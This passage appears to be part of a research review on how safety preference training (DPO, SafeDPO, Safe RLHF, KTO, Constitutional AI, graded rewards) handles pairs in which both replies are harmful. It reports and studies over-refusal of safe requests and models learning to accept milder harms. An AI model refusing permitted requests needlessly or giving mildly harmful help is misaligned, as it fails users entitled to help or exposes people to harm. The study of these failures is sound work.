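Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, also drop both-harmful pairs, arguing that a model can learn nothing useful from them. An ideally safe model would give both replies a probability near zero, so it wouldn't matter which ranked higher. That is true of the finished model, but at the start of training a model may give such replies often, and DPO gives the pair the same initial weight as any other. Ranking the two can then change the model's behaviour, for better or worse. Nguyen and colleagues report no run that keeps these pairs, so their experiments don't test the argument.

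### Acceptance, incomprehension or over-refusal?

Labels that mark the less harmful of two harmful replies probably don't cause over-refusal. SafeDPO drops every pair in which both replies are harmful, yet it refused more safe requests than DPO trained on harmlessness labels. More plausible causes are pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer, and training that moves the probabilities of replies too far from their starting values. Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a loss that keeps the probabilities of both replies closer to those values. Models trained with it were nearly as safe as those trained with DPO and made fewer needless refusals.

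Learned incomprehension seems to be mainly a problem with HH-RLHF, where many of the chosen replies are failed answers. In the samples that Duan and colleagues print from PKU-SafeRLHF, their DPO model's replies were typically brief and straightforward when it avoided harm. If failed answers cause the problem, removing pairs in which both replies are harmful wouldn't fix it, because pairs in which a confused reply beats a harmful one would remain.

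Models seem most likely to accept mild harm after SFT, which trains them to copy the preferred reply, even when it is harmful, without using the rejected one. In a human evaluation by Kim and colleagues, the model trained with SFT alone had an average safety score of 0.43, compared with 0.94 after SafeDPO. It was also more helpful (0.87 versus 0.50), so it was evidently answering many requests that the safer model declined. SFT may have taught it to give harmful help, but Alpaca, the starting model, may have been just as willing before SFT. The scores also don't separate mild harm from severe harm.

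Most of the evidence suggests that DPO with harmlessness labels and RLHF do not mainly teach models to treat the lesser harm as acceptable, since models trained in these ways usually became safer and often refused too much. They may still treat mild harm as acceptable on the kinds of request for which the data contained no good reply. Refusal counts and average scores would not reveal this, because a model can refuse most harmful requests and still give a slightly milder version of its old answer to the rest.

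## What can be done with a pair in which both replies are harmful?

A developer who finds both-harmful pairs in a dataset doesn't have to keep the lesser-evil labels. In the murder dialogue, M is the reply that hesitates before helping to frame a homeless man, and S is the one that adds a second killing. These are the main ways to treat that pair:

| Treatment | What happens to M | What happens to S | What the training data lose |
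|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the pair | Unused | Unused | Which reply is worse, and any training on this prompt |
| Add safety labels | Unsafe, less harmful | Unsafe, more harmful | Nothing |
| Mark each reply separately | Undesirable | Undesirable | Which reply is worse |
| Write a better reply | Revised until harmless | Revised or dropped | Which reply is worse |

All four need a verdict on each reply by itself, which the original label doesn't contain.

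### Discarding the pair

Kim and colleagues' SafeDPO method drops every pair in which both replies are unsafe and swaps the labels where an unsafe reply was preferred to a safe one. They prove that these rules follow from an objective that gives every unsafe reply a reward of minus infinity. The proof assumes that the starting model gives safe replies at least some small probability on every prompt. They consider this assumption mild because the model can always refuse.

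If a prompt has only one pair and the developer drops it, the model has to learn from other prompts how to handle that request. The dropped prompts also tend to be the ones on which the model fails most often. Dropping every pair in which both replies are harmful would remove nearly half of the pairs in the earlier PKU-SafeRLHF release.

Dropping pairs seems to improve safety, though by how much depends on the rest of the training. One other factor is SafeDPO's margin between safe and unsafe replies, which Nguyen and colleagues call a heuristic. Kim and colleagues tried the same margin with ordinary DPO on harmlessness labels, which keeps the both-harmful pairs. A cost model, which scores replies for harm, judged the results on the dataset's test prompts:

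| Training | Margin | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0 | 76.8% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 10 | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO | 10 | 97.2% |

DPO with the margin came within about three points of SafeDPO. The margin gives more weight in training to pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply. These may outweigh the pairs in which both replies are harmful, which would achieve much of the effect of discarding them. SafeDPO was still more helpful, but the runs differ in other ways besides the dropped pairs.

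#### Are small differences worth learning from?

Another argument for discarding is that the label in such a pair often marks only a slight difference. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested how useful slight differences are. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, measured the gap between its scores for the two replies in each pair, and trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps. They then used these reward models to train assistants. GPT-4 compared the assistants' replies with the dataset's chosen ones, and these are the win rates on harmlessness:

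| Model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 77% | 72% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86% | 89% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 77% | 84% |

The best large-gap subsets contained 40% to 60% of the data. The researchers picked the best subset for each model after seeing the results, which makes the method look better than it is, and some of the differences could be due to chance. But the other evidence also favours large-gap pairs. When GPT-4 labelled a sample of pairs 12 times each, it agreed with the human label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest. Reward models trained on the smallest-gap pairs did worse than random guessing.

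These results support dropping pairs with small score gaps, but those aren't necessarily the pairs in which both replies are harmful. Two good replies can also have nearly equal scores. M and S could have very different scores if nearly every rater prefers M, so a developer who filters by gap would keep that pair.

Discarding every both-harmful pair also throws away information about severity. A developer could preserve some of it by using the severity grades in PKU-SafeRLHF, for example to keep only pairs in which the less harmful reply was graded minor and the other severe. The grades are hard to assign automatically, though. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on their labels distinguished safe exchanges from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy but recognised only 47% of the minor harms as minor.

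#### Giving no preference when the verdicts tie

A labelling method from October 2026 avoids creating lesser-evil labels in the first place. In Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, a language model records simple facts about the prompt and each reply, such as the topic, whether the user asks for a specific method, and whether the reply refuses. Eight fixed rules turn these facts into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

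1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

If both replies get the same verdict, the method produces no preference label. M and S would presumably both count as harmful compliance, so neither would be labeled "chosen".

The rules for harm are crude, however. They count any informative answer to a how-to question on a sensitive topic as harmful compliance. If a user asks how to steal from an employer, an explanation of how companies catch fake suppliers is put in the same category as instructions for inventing one, and the method loses a useful pair. A reply that neither refuses nor offers any information counts as partial compliance, which ranks above harmful compliance, so gibberish can still be preferred to a harmful reply, as it often was in HH-RLHF.

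In the test, 11 of 481 pairs had tied verdicts and five more had a reply that no rule covered. The 11 ties don't measure how common both-harmful pairs are, because Lyu and Rahmani had selected pairs that already had a clear preference under an earlier version of the labels. After DPO on the remaining 465 pairs, a model refused 40.8% of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, down from 45.2%, and 85.0% of toxic requests, down from 86.1%. Most of the pairs trained the model to prefer a helpful answer to an unjustified refusal, so the test provides little evidence about harmful replies.

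### Adding a safety label to the comparison

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, keep the pair and its ranking but add a verdict of safe or unsafe on each reply. They train two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. A higher cost, C, means more harm. For the murder pair, in which both replies are unsafe, the cost model's loss is:

loss = −ln σ(C(S) − C(M)) − ln σ(C(S)) − ln σ(C(M))

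The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry comparison, which is small when S has a higher cost than M. Each of the other two terms is small when its reply's cost is above zero. For a safe reply, the sign inside the brackets flips, so the cost must be below zero for the term to be small. Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the cost of an imaginary reply on the line between safe and unsafe.

This supplies the zero point that an ordinary reward model lacks. Suppose the cost model gives M a cost of 1.0 and S a cost of 3.2. The comparison term is 0.11 and the total loss is 0.46. If we subtract 4.2 from both costs, the comparison term stays the same because M and S are still 2.2 apart. But both costs are now below zero, so both replies count as safe and the total loss rises to 4.66. The cost model can therefore learn that M is less harmful than S and still unacceptable.

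The comparison pushes M's cost down, while the safety label pushes it up. When all costs start at zero, these pushes cancel exactly at first, and only S's cost changes. As S's cost rises, the comparison's push on M weakens, so M's cost rises too. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which a harmless reply gets an unsafe score because the other reply in its pair was even safer. It gives a counterexample in which this error persists with as few as five replies.

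In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards the assistant for helpfulness minus the cost times a multiplier, which increases when the average cost is too high. If a refusal has a cost of −2 and M has a cost of 1, M can still get a higher reward if its helpfulness score exceeds the refusal's by more than three times the multiplier. The safety condition applies to the average cost over all replies, so very safe replies can offset some harmful ones.

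After three rounds of training and fresh red-teaming, the method had reduced the share of replies that human raters found harmful from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B, the starting model, to 2.45%. When the researchers replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. That difference is some of the best evidence that comparisons contain useful information beyond a safe-or-unsafe label, although the experiment didn't separate comparisons of two unsafe replies from the rest.

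*Llama 2* (2023) reports that after Meta added a similar safety term to a reward model, the share of unsafe replies the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Its accuracy at picking the preferred one of two unsafe replies barely changed, from 59.5% to 59.9%.

### Marking each reply separately

A developer can also give up the comparison and mark M and S as two bad replies. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a training method that needs only a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable" on single replies. *SLIME* (2026) gives the loss for an undesirable reply y as:

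loss = λ_U × σ(β(r(y) − z₀)), where r(y) = ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here r(y) measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began, z₀ is a reference point based on how far the model as a whole has moved, and λ_U sets how heavily undesirable replies count. The loss shrinks as the reply becomes less likely. For a desirable reply, the loss shrinks as the reply becomes more likely.

If both replies are marked undesirable, training lowers the probability of both M and S. If an assistant starts with 30% refusals, 40% M and 30% S, and training halves the weight of both harmful replies, refusals rise to 46%. As with the downward version of anchored preference optimization, the loss doesn't ensure that the freed probability goes to refusals, and a real model might move it to some third way of helping. Adding good replies to similar prompts could steer where the probability goes. The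 dataset may not need many of them, since KTO matched DPO on general quality with up to 90% fewer desirable examples.

However, the marks must come from judging each reply on its own. To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into two examples and marked the preferred reply as desirable. Their training data included Anthropic's comparisons. Under that conversion, M is marked "desirable" even though the original label meant only that it was less harmful than S. DPO at least keeps the comparison with S. A developer who applies KTO to HH-RLHF without relabelling it could therefore make the problem worse.

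Marking both replies as undesirable loses the difference in severity, though a larger λ_U (KTO's weight on undesirable replies) for severe harms could restore some of it. None of the KTO experiments tested this labelling on pairs in which both replies are harmful. Duan and colleagues tried a similar method, training on rejected replies alone, and got far better results when the model also had good replies to learn from.

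### Writing a better reply

A direct remedy for a pair with no good reply is to write one, as in the first stage of *Constitutional AI*. Bai and colleagues gave red-team prompts to an assistant trained only to be helpful, whose first replies were usually harmful. They asked the same model to criticise its reply according to a principle drawn from a list of sixteen, and then to rewrite it. They repeated this four times per prompt and trained a new model to imitate the revisions.

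In one example of critique and revision, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app for it. The criticism is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The revised reply advises against hacking the network and warns of legal trouble. The harmful draft is used only as something to correct, so no reply is labelled "chosen" for being less harmful than another.

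The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. With further revisions, a preference model's harmlessness scores kept rising while its helpfulness scores fell. That preference model was trained on human comparisons, and the researchers warn that its high scores are less reliable. They also trained on the revisions from every step, so the model could learn to imitate any harm left in the early ones. The criticisms were sometimes inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking for a revision without a criticism worked about as well.

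Imitating the revisions made the new model less harmful than the helpful-only assistant, but more harmful than one trained by RLHF on human comparisons of both kinds. A second stage, which used comparisons by an AI rater, then made it less harmful than both of those models. Comparisons were evidently still useful, and the replies being compared now came from a model that had learned from better examples.

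Sampling more replies is an easier way to find a good one. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) samples several replies to each prompt and picks as "chosen" one that is both informative and confidently harmless, so it seldom chooses a terse refusal. This works only if the model writes such a reply at least occasionally. For prompts where it almost never does, somebody has to write one or revise an existing reply.

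### How do laboratories grade replies now?

OpenAI described the training it used for GPT-5 in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, published in August 2025. During reinforcement learning, one model scores each reply for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A reply with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A refusal can get a good reward if it includes an explanation and offers safe alternatives.

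Two severely harmful replies would both score 0, so neither would be favored. Milder violations get scores in between, though, and can still score higher than a refusal. A slightly unsafe reply with a safety score of 0.6 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets 0.54 overall, while a curt refusal with scores of 1 and 0.4 gets 0.40. Absolute grading can also teach a model to accept a lesser harm, then, if the grader is lenient about mild violations and the model hasn't learned to refuse helpfully. In OpenAI's controlled comparison with refusal training, however, the new method made replies safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and the remaining failures were less severe.

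An earlier method, Rule-Based Rewards, also grades individual replies. As Lyu and Rahmani describe it, a language model estimates how likely a reply is to satisfy each of several written rules, and fitted weights combine these probabilities into a reward.

Written rules don't remove the forced choice by themselves. The AI rater in *Constitutional AI* followed written principles and still had to pick one of two replies. Pairwise training for safety continued after 2022. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety reward model, built on Llama 3 8B, that learned from expert comparisons of replies to harmful prompts.

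A model judge can reintroduce the "less harmful" label whenever it has to pick between two bad replies. Letting it reject both would help. Having it grade each reply separately would also help, as long as the developer doesn't then convert the grades into a preference.

Training can still compare harmful replies with each other even when each is scored separately. Several reinforcement learning algorithms, such as the widely used GRPO, compare each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. If a model writes three severely harmful replies that earn 0 and a milder one that earns 0.2, the milder one is above average and becomes more likely. A single good refusal in the group would earn more and could raise the average enough to make the milder harmful reply less likely. This is one reason to teach a model good replies before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI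 does this by using a judge model to filter out unsafe answers, then training the model to imitate the good ones that remain.

### Where is the line between safe and unsafe?

Most of these remedies require someone to decide what counts as unsafe, and the auditors of HH-RLHF found that people disagree about that. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* treats anything with possible malicious use as unsafe, whereas OpenAI has become more permissive. Its older policy on crime had the model refuse requests for anything resembling instructions. Under the newer one, the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. Two raters can agree that M is less harmful than S without agreeing on what counts as unsafe, and their comparison stays valid when the policy changes.

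That is an advantage, but raters also disagree about comparisons, as Anthropic's researchers and workers often did. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified replies as safe or unsafe with 86% accuracy, but ranked pairs by harm with only 70% accuracy. The gap may be partly because many replies are obviously safe or unsafe, while many pairs are close in harm. Still, these results give no reason to think that comparing harms is easier than classifying single replies.

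An assistant also has to answer or refuse each request, so it will draw a line between requests it answers and requests it refuses, even if its developers haven't agreed on one. If the data contain only comparisons, nobody has chosen that line. An explicit line can be wrong, but people can inspect and debate it.

Developers can also make the rules for what counts as acceptable easier to change. Lyu and Rahmani store the facts behind each verdict, so they can change a rule and recompute the labels without running the language model again. If the new rule makes M acceptable and leaves S unacceptable, a pair that had no preferred reply becomes an ordinary pair with M as the safe winner. If both replies remain unacceptable, the pair still has no preferred reply.
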